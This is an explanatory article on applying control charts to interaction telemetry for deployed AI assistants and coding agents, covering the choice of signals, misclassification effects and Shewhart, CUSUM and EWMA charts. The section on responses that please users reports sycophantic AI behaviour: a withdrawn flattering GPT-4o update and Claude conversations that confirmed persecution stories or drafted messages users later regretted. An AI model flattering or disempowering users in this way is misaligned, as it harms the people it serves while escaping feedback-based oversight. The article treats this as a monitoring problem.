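# Statistical process control for monitoring deployed AI behavior through interaction telemetry

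## Control charts and interaction telemetry: the background

Statistical process control is a set of methods for distinguishing a real change in a process from its normal variation. Engineers developed it for factories in the 1920s. Its main tool is the control chart, a plot of a statistic over time with limits that the statistic should rarely cross while the process stays the same. Companies that run AI models face a similar problem, because the share of users who are unhappy with a chat assistant or a coding agent varies from day to day even when nobody has changed the system.

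In April 2026 Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an account of several weeks of complaints about its coding agent. Anthropic wrote that its engineers began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither the staff's own use of the product nor the company's tests initially reproduced the problems, though the complaints later proved justified. Control charts are meant to distinguish real changes from normal variation. To use one, someone must first measure how much the feedback normally varies, then decide how far from normal a new figure must be before anyone investigates.

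### Two kinds of variation

Walter Shewhart of the Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Shewhart explained the reasoning with the example of a person writing the letter "a" repeatedly. No two letters are alike, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead is not uniform, and there are many other small influences that nobody could list in full. Shewhart called such unknown influences chance causes. Despite them, one person's letters stay within a certain range and look different from another person's. Shewhart called a process controlled, or "in control", when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary.

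Some influences, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material, are not part of the stable background. Shewhart called these assignable causes and assumed that engineers could find and remove them. It is hard to judge from the figures alone whether one is present.

One of his own examples shows how a chart helps. It plots the percentage of inspected telephone apparatus that was defective in each of twelve months. For a product labelled Type A, inspectors examined about 480 units a month and found 1.1% defective on average. Ten of the monthly figures were between 0.5% and 1.2%, but May's was 3.0% and October's was 2.8%. An upper limit set three standard errors above the average comes to roughly 2.5%. A standard error is the typical size of the chance fluctuation in a sample of that size. May and October are above the limit, so an engineer should look for a cause. A second product, Type B,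 also reached 3.0% in one month, February, from an average just under 1%. But inspectors examined only about 150 units of it a month, and percentages vary more by chance in smaller samples. The limit for Type B is therefore higher, at about 3.3%, and an engineer doesn't need to look for a cause for the February figure.

Shewhart said that no theorem could show such limits to be the right ones, so they had to work in practice. His first evidence came from about thirty telephone items that factories made by the million. As engineers tracked down the causes behind points outside the limits, the share of results in control rose from 68% in 1923–24 to 84% by late 1926, and average defects fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. He conceded that this evidence was one-sided, since it showed only that points outside the limits had causes worth finding. For points inside the limits, he used tests of a new insulating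 material. Researchers took 204 measurements of electrical resistance and averaged them in fours. Several averages fell outside the limits, and the researchers found and removed several causes. All the averages in the next series fell inside the limits, and the researchers found no more causes to remove despite considerable further work.

### Baselines, false alarms and run lengths

Practitioners use control charts in two phases. In Phase I, they use past data to estimate a baseline, meaning the level and spread they will treat as normal, and compute limits from it. In Phase II, they compare new data with those limits as the data arrive.

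Suppose a company wants to chart its regeneration rate, the share of responses for which the user asks for another version. It computes control limits from the daily rates of the past two months and investigates the days outside them. On one of those days an outage forced people to retry, so the analysts drop that day and compute the limits again. When the remaining days look stable, Phase I ends and Phase II begins. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring Univariate Processes Using Control Charts*, warn against removing unusual values too freely, because losing valid data biases the estimates. They also argue that most of what people learn about a process comes from Phase I, which researchers neglect in favor of Phase II. If the AI model was already malfunctioning throughout the two months, the malfunction becomes part of the baseline.

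A process can be "in control" even if its quality is unacceptable. NIST notes that a factory process can be perfectly predictable with an average that is too high or too low. Similarly, an assistant that consistently gets a fifth of its answers wrong could stay in control indefinitely. A process may also have changed even if every point on its chart is inside the limits. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes a chart of 30 points, all within the limits, where the first 25 lie above the center line and the last five below it. That pattern needs an explanation.

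Any rule for reading a chart will sometimes raise a false alarm on ordinary variation and sometimes miss a real change. Anhøj's *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter of an online book about statistical process control in healthcare, reports a simulation of 2,000 charts with 24 points each. Half of them contained a shift of two standard deviations in the last twelve points. Two rules based on runs of points rather than single extreme points detected 885 of the 1,000 shifts and raised false alarms on 73 of the 1,000 charts without a shift. Wider limits or stricter rules would reduce false alarms but miss more real shifts.

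Analysts usually express this trade-off as the average run length (ARL), the expected number of plotted points until a chart signals. While the process is unchanged, the ARL equals 1/α, where α is the probability that any one point triggers a false alarm. If the points are independent and normally distributed, limits at three standard errors give α = 0.0027 and an ARL of about 370. A chart with one point a day would then produce a false alarm about once a year, and a chart with one point an hour about every fifteen days. A company that watches fifty daily charts should expect roughly one false alarm a week.

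After a real change the ARL becomes 1/(1 − β), where β is the probability that a point stays inside the limits despite the change. With the same limits, an upward shift of three standard errors takes two points on average to detect, and a shift of one standard error takes about 44. Researchers mostly design for an in-control ARL of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the figure by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed ones. For an AI product, a false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time, while a missed change may leave users with a faulty product for weeks.

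### What interaction telemetry adds

Interaction telemetry is a record of what users and the product do, such as clicks, retries, interruptions and session ends. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes each completed interaction as Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ), where Pₜ is the prompt with its context, Rₜ is the model's response, and Uₜ is any feedback that follows from the user, software tools or the surroundings. Most telemetry signals come from Uₜ. An analyst reduces each interaction to a score and watches the sequence of scores for a lasting shift.

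Before release, developers evaluate their models on sets of tasks with a scoring rule. These evaluations let them compare versions under the same conditions, but they have to pick the tasks before they see what users will do. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) treat monitoring as an extension of testing because no test suite can cover every situation that arises in use. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar case for language models and recommends adding prompts and failures from production logs to the next round of tests.

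A developer can also keep a standing benchmark by running the same tasks on the live system at regular intervals. Because the tasks never change, a change in the users cannot cause a falling score. But a benchmark detects only the failures its tasks trigger. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) adds that a benchmark score does not estimate performance in deployment, where people adapt to the system and so change the data it receives.

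Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-down or a written complaint, come from real use and state a judgement outright, but only from people who choose to give them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, responded to public complaints that the agent had got worse. The team improved its feedback command, told users about it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The reports were valuable because engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware involved. But the number of reports would be a poor measure to chart, because publicizing a feedback command brings in more complaints whether or not the model has changed.

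Telemetry can cover every session without asking users for their opinions, but each signal is a measurable action that serves only as a proxy for quality. Someone may regenerate an answer because it was wrong, or because they want to see a second version of a poem. Coarse signals can also miss problems. The Codex team's top-line product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem while public complaints were growing. The team learned more when it related hourly user retention to details of each request, including the software version, time of day and hardware.

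### Four sources of change

A telemetry chart can move because the model's weights have changed. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. The developer changes them by training the model further or replacing it with a new version.

It can also change because of the software and prompts around the model. Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of 2026 to this layer and found that its API, which gives programs direct access to the models, was unaffected. Tibo reports that a bug in the Codex code that constrains the model's choice of words made the model switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

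The serving hardware can also affect performance, and a company may run one model on several kinds of machine. The Codex team ran its evaluations on each kind, found slight performance problems on some older machines, and took those machines out of service.

Lastly, the users and their tasks change. Over the period of the Codex complaints, people connected more external tools to the agent. A larger share of sessions also grew long enough to need compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary. The team found in tests that performance falls as compactions accumulate within a session. Users could get worse results from the same weights on the same machines because they were working differently. A new group of customers with harder problems would also raise the correction rate, the share of user turns in which the user says or shows that the previous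 response was wrong or unwanted.

### Drift and degradation

Writers on the subject use "drift" loosely. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) equates "model drift" with a loss of performance. Naveed and colleagues use "data drift" for a change in the inputs, "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and predictions, and "performance decay" for the decline that may follow. It is clearer to distinguish drift from degradation. Drift is a change over time, in any direction, in the inputs, the model's behavior or how users react. Degradation is a change that makes the system worse by a stated standard.

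Much drift is not degradation. Anthropic describes its model Claude Opus 4.7 as wordier than its predecessor, which makes it better at hard problems. Some users will interrupt the longer responses more often, so a chart of interruptions would rise after the switch. Whether the model got worse for them depends on what they use it for. Guan and colleagues cite a study that asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That is a large change, but the figure alone does not show how many of the new answers were worse, or how many would have differed on a second try the same afternoon.

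The same caution applies to apparent improvements. A falling regeneration rate may mean that answers have improved or that frustrated users have stopped trying.

### With labels and without

Control charts for deployed models are most developed in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier work that applied them to the inputs of medical AI and to radiological data. Routine practice lags well behind the research. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

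Most of these models make predictions, such as a risk estimate or a diagnosis, that may later be checked against the true outcome. That outcome, called a label, makes it possible to monitor the predictions directly. *Monitoring the Calibration of Probability Forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) compares each predicted probability with what happened and adds up the evidence that the two no longer agree. Its example is a neural network that sorts pictures into vehicles and animals. The method requires the outcomes but no access to the network's internals.

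Even in medicine, labels are often late, expensive or missing. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their proposal because they consider monitoring still unsolved for simpler predictive systems. Without labels, an analyst can still compare a model's recent outputs with a stored sample of earlier ones, as *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* suggests for language models. This comparison detects drift but cannot show degradation, because it doesn't measure which set of outputs was better.

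The operator of a chat assistant rarely learns the right answer to a request for a cover letter or for advice about a quarrel. The operator can see the user's reaction, though, and Xie includes a "human correction signal" among the quantities that a chart for a language model might follow. A correction is in effect a partial label, and it arrives only when the user notices the mistake and objects. Xie's article argues for the approach but reports no trial on live traffic. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) extends the idea to groups of AI agents, where, as Xie notes, a fixed baseline may not be adequate because the agents learn and drift.

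## Choosing what to count: corrections, regenerations, abandonment and interruptions

To chart a proxy, an analyst has to decide which events to count and what to divide them by. A chart of the total number of corrections would rise whenever more people used the product, so the analyst needs a rate. The denominator should include only the occasions on which a user could have taken the action. The first message in a conversation can't correct anything, for example, so it does not belong in the correction rate. These definitions would work for most products:

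| Signal | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | User turns that say or show that the previous response was wrong or unwanted | User turns after the first in each conversation |
| Regeneration rate | Responses for which the user asks for another version | Responses shown with a working regenerate button |
| Abandonment rate | Sessions that end before the task appears finished, under a stated rule | Sessions with a recognizable task |
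| Interruption rate | Agent turns that the user stops before the agent finishes | Agent turns started |

All four are imperfect. Users take these actions for reasons other than a bad response, and many bad responses lead to none of them.

### Corrections

Of these signals, corrections come closest to a direct statement about quality, but people define them differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, counts a message as pushback if the person says the agent got something wrong, stops it partway, or changes the approach because of what it did. It doesn't count messages that give the next step, ask for an explanation, or add information the agent could not have had. For example, if an agent indents a file with spaces and the user replies, "Use tabs," the reply is a correction when the user had already asked for tabs. If the agent had no way to know, the reply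 is new information.

Under the same rule, a question that doubts the agent's choice counts as a full correction. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a skeptical question only a fifth of the weight of an explicit correction. Either choice is defensible, but switching between them would move the chart even if the model had not changed, so the rule has to stay the same from Phase I onward.

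Wu and colleagues also tested whether corrections track quality. They rebuilt 109 programming tasks from recorded sessions and had seven AI models attempt each task twice. A language model played the original user and objected to the agent's work when warranted. Models that passed more often needed fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of the time and needed a weighted average of 1.38 corrections per attempt, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% of the time and needed 2.17.

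This experiment was more controlled than deployment, because every model faced the same tasks and the researchers had told the simulated user to speak up when the work went off track. Even so, the correction counts did not separate models of similar ability. GPT-5.5 passed 58% of the time and GLM-5.1 passed 52%, yet GPT-5.5 needed slightly more correction (1.59 against 1.54).

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the details. These users normally steer an agent by correcting it, so a high correction rate is not alarming in itself.

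Users signal failures much less often in ordinary chat. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to examine 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was plainly visible in 12% and mixed in the remaining 9%.

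Part of the explanation is that most of the conversations had only one user turn, so they contained no later message in which the user could object. But even in longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. These figures depend on a language model's judgment of what the user wanted, which is hard to check when the user never objected. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-turn prompts and found fewer failures, though most were still invisible. That doesn't show whether people now object more often, because no user saw the new answers.

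Whether a failure becomes visible also depends on who is using the product. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a language model rated how skillfully people used AI in about 27,000 WildChat conversations. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure and 59% of those failures were visible, so about 38% of conversations had a visible failure. Among the least skilled, 24% of conversations contained a failure and 12% of those failures were visible, so about 3% had a visible failure. In a product with only these two groups, if the skilled group grew from 5% to 10% of conversations, the share with a visible failure would rise from 4.6% to 6.4% without any change to the model.

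### Finding corrections automatically

A large product needs software to find the corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this problem in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models. They assigned one of six labels to each user turn after the first. Two were positive feedback and no feedback, and the other four were kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and says how to fix it, or asks for something the response left out.

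The researchers labeled 109 conversations by hand. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of 34 second turns contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 turns from the fifth onward. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. These shares are too high to use as a baseline for ordinary traffic, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project that had selected examples of feedback, and the WildChat sample left out the many conversations with only one turn. But the LMSYS figures suggest that feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. If a product change makes conversations longer, the correction rate may rise for that reason alone, so an analyst should compare turns at the same position in the conversation.

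Human annotators agreed fairly well on which turns contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, flagged 36% of the turns that contained feedback and, by the paper's error counts, 47% of the turns that did not. A chart of those flags would tend to fall as feedback became more common. Asked to choose between positive, negative and no feedback, the model found 58% of the negative turns, but only 30% of the turns it marked as negative were. Newer models would probably do better. Baumann and colleagues compared several models and prompts with human labels before choosing one, and a company should do the same before it charts anything.

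Liu and colleagues also tried to use negative feedback for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had objected to, either with the objection in view or from scratch, and trained two small models on the rewrites. The results were mixed. With LMSYS data, showing GPT-4o-mini the objections raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.53 to 6.68 on a test of 80 short questions, but lowered its score from 28.7 to 24.5 on a test with longer and harder questions.

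Users caused some of the noise. In LMSYS, the requests that led to negative feedback were vaguer than average, so an objection could reflect a poor request as much as a poor answer. An earlier version of the study, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reports that the usefulness of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first prompt. Praise was also unreliable, because people often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

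This noise is a smaller problem for monitoring than for training. If a user was mistaken about an answer, the training example based on their reaction is wrong, but a control chart is still useful when many users are mistaken, as long as they are about as common this month as last month.

### Regenerations

Logging clicks on a regenerate button requires no classifier, but a click alone doesn't show why the user wanted another version. Some people click because the connection dropped halfway through an answer, and others to see whether the model will repeat itself. Curiosity is more likely with creative requests than with factual ones, so it helps to chart regenerations separately for each type of request.

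The definition also gives a lot of weight to persistent users. If someone clicks the button four times after one prompt, the log contains five responses, four of which led to another request, for a regeneration rate of 80%. Counting each prompt once, as regenerated or not, keeps a few persistent users from moving the chart.

The regeneration rate does not capture wrong answers that users believe, or requests that users retype instead of clicking the regenerate button. Liu and colleagues' "rephrasing" label covers the retyped requests. If a redesign makes the button harder to find, clicks will fall and rephrasings may rise, so an analyst who watches only clicks could wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

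### Abandonment

Sessions have no obvious moment when the user gives up, so the analyst needs a waiting period, such as 30 minutes without activity, and a rule for judging whether the task was finished. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg, reads the answer and leaves has not abandoned anything, but the log would look the same if the answer had been useless.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, measures abandonment only among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Such a session counts as abandoned if a classifier labels it a failure and the agent wrote no lines of code. By this rule, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, and everyone else abandoned 5–7%. An influx of beginners could therefore raise the abandonment rate even if the agent hasn't changed.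 The rule also excludes any session in which the agent wrote code, even if the code was useless and the user left quickly.

Potts and Sudhof found that the most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. They suggest that failures often drive people to leave, which is plausible, but the transcript ends where the reason might have appeared. Some failures also keep people from leaving, since a user who spends two hours trying to repair an agent's mistake produces a long, active session.

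Abandoned sessions may also be missing from the data. If an app sends its records only when a session closes properly, sessions that crash go unrecorded. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the average success rating was 73.2 out of 100. They calculated that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and never logged, and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9. With 30% missing, it would be 51.2.

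### Interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to how people supervise the agent. New users tend to approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users more often let the agent run with automatic approval and stop it when something goes wrong. They may also give it harder tasks. Either way, a rush of new customers would lower the interruption rate and could hide a real fault.

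Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The most common were:

- to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%)
- Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%)
- the user had received enough help to continue alone (7%)
- the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the code (7%)
- the user changed the requirements (5%)

The last three reasons make up 19% of interruptions and involve no complaint about the agent. The largest group is ambiguous because it combines corrections with context the agent may have had no way of knowing. Even the complaints about slowness could be due to an overloaded server rather than the model. Since a change in any one group can move the total, an analyst should chart them separately if the classifier is good enough.

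As agents improve, there are fewer interruptions to count. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Part of this decrease is good news, because a better agent needs less help, but it also leaves the analyst with less data per session and more unsupervised work between interventions.

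The problem is clearest in the longest turns. From October 2025 to January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If the user steps away during such a turn, the agent can be wrong for most of an hour without being interrupted. But the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, so this affects only a small share of turns so far.

### A counter for swearing

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers found code that scans prompts for signs of frustration, including profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". If a prompt matches one of a fixed list of patterns, the program records the message as negative but doesn't otherwise change its behavior.

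Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the team uses the count. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes a reply in which Cherny described it as one of several signals of whether people are having a good experience. The team displays it on a dashboard, in a chart named after the most common swear word. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the leaked code, thought the signal measured whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. Kim pointed out that matching patterns costs almost nothing, whereas running a language model on every prompt would be expensive.

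A fixed list also suits a control chart because it applies the same rule every day. If a company uses a language model to detect frustration and then upgrades it, the chart may jump because the detector has changed.

The list still produces errors. People swear at their own code, at their employer or in delight, and they paste in error messages and comments that other people wrote. Most annoyed people probably don't swear at all, and an English list will miss swearing in other languages. Privacy objections aside, the count is easy to add as a supplement to the correction rate but could not replace it.

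### How mistakes in the proxy shrink a real change

The effect of all these mistakes can be calculated. Let p be the true share of bad responses. Sensitivity, Se, is the probability that a bad response triggers the proxy. Specificity, Sp, is the probability that an acceptable response does not trigger it. The proxy fires after some of the bad responses and, by mistake, after some of the acceptable ones, so its observed rate p* is:

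p* = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

p* = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

If the true rate changes by d, the proxy changes by (Se + Sp − 1)d. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (Chen and Yang, 2022) starts from the same relation for factories where inspectors sometimes record good items as faulty and faulty items as good.

Suppose that a proxy for bad responses has a sensitivity (Se) of 0.6 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.97, and that bad responses rise from 4% to 5% of all responses. At first the proxy correctly flags 0.6 × 4% = 2.4% of responses and wrongly flags 0.03 × 96% = 2.88%, for a total of 5.28%, so more than half of its flags are false. After the rise, the total is 3% + 2.85% = 5.85%. The proxy's flag rate therefore rises by only about a tenth when bad responses rise by a quarter.

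A sensitivity of 0.6 may be optimistic for corrections. In the WildChat conversations Potts and Sudhof examined, only 21% of failures were visible or mixed. With Se at 0.21 and the same specificity, the rise of one percentage point would move the proxy by 0.18 points. For GPT-4o-mini in Liu and colleagues' yes-or-no test, Se was about 0.36 and Sp about 0.53, so Se + Sp − 1 was −0.11, and more feedback would have produced fewer flags.

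An analyst who knows Se and Sp can reverse the formula and estimate the true rate:

p = (p* − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Chen and Yang build a corrected chart in this way. The correction matters when the limits come from a known true rate, because the uncorrected data would then be at the wrong level. But it doesn't recover the lost information, because dividing by 0.57 multiplies both the shift and the standard error by 1.75. If the baseline comes from the same proxy, the corrected and uncorrected charts will signal on the same days.

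The formula also assumes that Se and Sp stay constant. If specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.96 while 4% of responses were bad, the proxy would rise from 5.28% to 6.24%, a bigger jump than the real increase in failures caused. A more prominent regenerate button or a new group of fussy customers could lower specificity this way. To catch such changes, a company can have people regularly label a random sample of responses, including those that nobody complained about.

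### When worse responses please the user

Unlike the failures discussed so far, some bad responses are no more likely than acceptable ones to trigger a complaint. A model that flatters people, confirms their suspicions or tells them what to do may harm them and still leave them satisfied, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming elaborate stories of persecution and writing romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending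 on the subject.

The researchers then looked at a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some people later regretted messages that the assistant had drafted for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". But a person who regrets a message the next day may never go back to change the rating.

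This evidence is limited because few people rate their conversations, and a thumbs-up is not the same as the absence of a correction. The study also measured the potential for harm more often than harm itself. Still, people who approve of a response will probably correct it less, regenerate it less and stay longer.

An adapted version of the misclassification formula shows the effect. Suppose that acceptable responses trigger a complaint 3% of the time, as in the earlier example, but pleasing and harmful ones only 1% of the time. If five in every hundred responses change from acceptable to pleasing and harmful, the complaint rate falls by 5% × (3% − 1%) = 0.1 percentage points. The chart shows a slight improvement even though the product has become much worse. Collecting more data would only make the analyst more confident that complaints had fallen.

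Users can also miss harm unrelated to flattery. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code with sessions in which the agent and the user both contributed. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in the first group and 56% in the second, and pushed back about equally often in both. But an automated scanner found that the first group's code introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line, so acceptance and pushback can look healthy even when the code is less safe. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of projects, so the comparison does not prove that less careful review caused the difference.

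An analyst can set a lower limit as well as an upper one and investigate unexplained falls in complaints. This would help detect a large fall, but not one as small as in the example. For failures that users enjoy or can't see, a company needs a measure that doesn't depend on users' reactions, such as the security scanner or a regular review of randomly chosen conversations.

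## Drawing the chart: Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA

Once an analyst has chosen a signal and a denominator, each day of traffic gives one proportion, such as the day's regeneration rate. Three kinds of chart suit such a series. A Shewhart chart treats each day separately. CUSUM and EWMA charts accumulate evidence across days, so they are better at detecting small, lasting changes.

The examples below use a product with 10,000 responses a day and a baseline regeneration rate of 5%. At first we assume that the baseline is known exactly and that the days are independent, though in real telemetry the days often aren't independent.

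### The Shewhart p-chart

Let p be the baseline proportion and n the number of responses in a day. If every response has the same chance p of leading to a regeneration, independently of the others, the standard error of the daily proportion is:

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The control limits are p ± 3σ. With p = 0.05 and n = 10,000, σ is 0.218 percentage points, so the limits are about 4.35% and 5.65%.

The main settings are the multiplier, normally 3, and the period that each point covers. The limits change from day to day because n does. On a Sunday with only 4,000 responses, they would widen to 3.97% and 6.03%. With fewer than about 170 responses a day, the lower limit would fall below zero and the chart could never signal an improvement.

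This chart is best at catching large, sudden changes. If a faulty release raised the regeneration rate to 6%, the chart would signal on the first day more than nine times in ten. But it tests each day's rate separately, so a rate of 5.4% every day for a month would never trigger it.

### The CUSUM chart

A CUSUM chart adds up deviations from the baseline. The analyst first converts each day's rate xᵢ to standard errors, yᵢ = (xᵢ − p)/σ, and then updates two sums that both start at zero:

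Cᵢ⁺ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁⁺ + yᵢ − k)

Cᵢ⁻ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁⁻ − yᵢ − k)

The first sum tracks increases and the second tracks decreases. The chart signals when either one exceeds the decision limit h.

The reference value k is an allowance that the analyst subtracts every day, which keeps pulling both sums back to zero while the process is in control. If the rate rises by more than k standard errors, the upper sum tends to climb. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give k = δ/2 as the best choice for catching a shift of δ standard errors. A smaller k suits smaller shifts but slows the chart's reaction to large ones. A common choice is h = 5 with k = 0.5, which targets a shift of one standard error.

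Machine learning engineers may know this chart as the Page-Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically equivalent but set up differently in practice. In quality control, the baseline is a target or comes from Phase I. Users of the Page-Hinkley test most often use the average of all observations so far, including the current one, and pay little attention to how much the process normally varies. With this baseline, a lasting fault gradually raises the average, which makes the fault harder to detect.

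### The EWMA chart

An EWMA chart plots a running average that gives recent days more weight:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁, with z₀ = p

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today's rate gets 20% of the weight, yesterday's gets 16%, and the day before's gets 12.8%. When λ = 1 the chart becomes a Shewhart chart, and a small λ makes it behave more like a CUSUM. The limits on day i are:

p ± Lσ√( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ] )

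The term in square brackets makes the limits narrow at first, because the average starts exactly at the baseline and moves away from it only gradually. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the upper limit in the regeneration example is 5.13% on day 1 and levels off at 5.21% within about two weeks.

Like a CUSUM, an EWMA chart is good at detecting small, sustained shifts, but it is easier to explain to colleagues because the plotted value is an estimate of the current rate.

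### One series on three charts

The table shows an invented series. The true regeneration rate is 5% for the first eight days. From day 9 it is 5.22%, an increase of one standard error, or about 22 extra regenerations a day.

| Day | Regeneration rate (%) | Upper CUSUM | EWMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.92 | 0.00 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 5.15 | 0.19 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 4.78 | 0.00 | 4.97 |
| 4 | 5.07 | 0.00 | 4.99 |
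| 5 | 5.31 | 0.92 | 5.05 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 0.00 | 5.02 |
| 7 | 4.71 | 0.00 | 4.96 |
| 8 | 5.12 | 0.05 | 4.99 |
| 9 | 5.21 | 0.51 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 4.98 | 0.00 | 5.02 |
| 11 | 5.41 | 1.38 | 5.10 |
| 12 | 5.17 | 1.66 | 5.11 |
| 13 | 5.08 | 1.53 | 5.11 |
| 14 | 5.46 | 3.14 | 5.18 |
| 15 | 5.23 | 3.69 | 5.19 |
| 16 | 5.37 | 4.89 | 5.22 (signal) |
| 17 | 4.95 | 4.16 | 5.17 |
| 18 | 5.49 | 5.91 (signal) | 5.23 |
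| 19 | 5.27 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| 20 | 5.18 | 6.98 | 5.23 |

The Shewhart chart never signals, because even the highest rate, 5.49% on day 18, is below its limit of 5.65%. The EWMA chart signals on day 16, the eighth day of the higher rate. The CUSUM chart signals on day 18, when the rate is 2.25 standard errors above the baseline and the sum goes from 4.16 to 4.16 + 2.25 − 0.5 = 5.91, which is above its limit of 5. The EWMA chart was faster here by luck, and with other random numbers the CUSUM chart could have signaled first.

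A CUSUM chart also provides a rough estimate of the new level. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula p + kσ + σC⁺/N, where N is the number of consecutive days the sum has been above zero. On day 18, N is 8 and the estimate is 5.27%, close to the true 5.22%. The sum last rose from zero on day 11, two days after the real change, so an engineer looking for the cause would start with what changed around day 11.

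### How long each chart takes

A single series shows little about average performance. The same textbook chapter gives ARLs calculated for independent, normally distributed data. A p-chart with 500 expected regenerations a day is close enough to normal for these figures to be a good guide. The first row of the table gives the in-control ARLs, and each of the other rows gives the ARLs after a shift of the size listed in that row.

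| Shift (standard errors) | Shewhart, 3σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.9589 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

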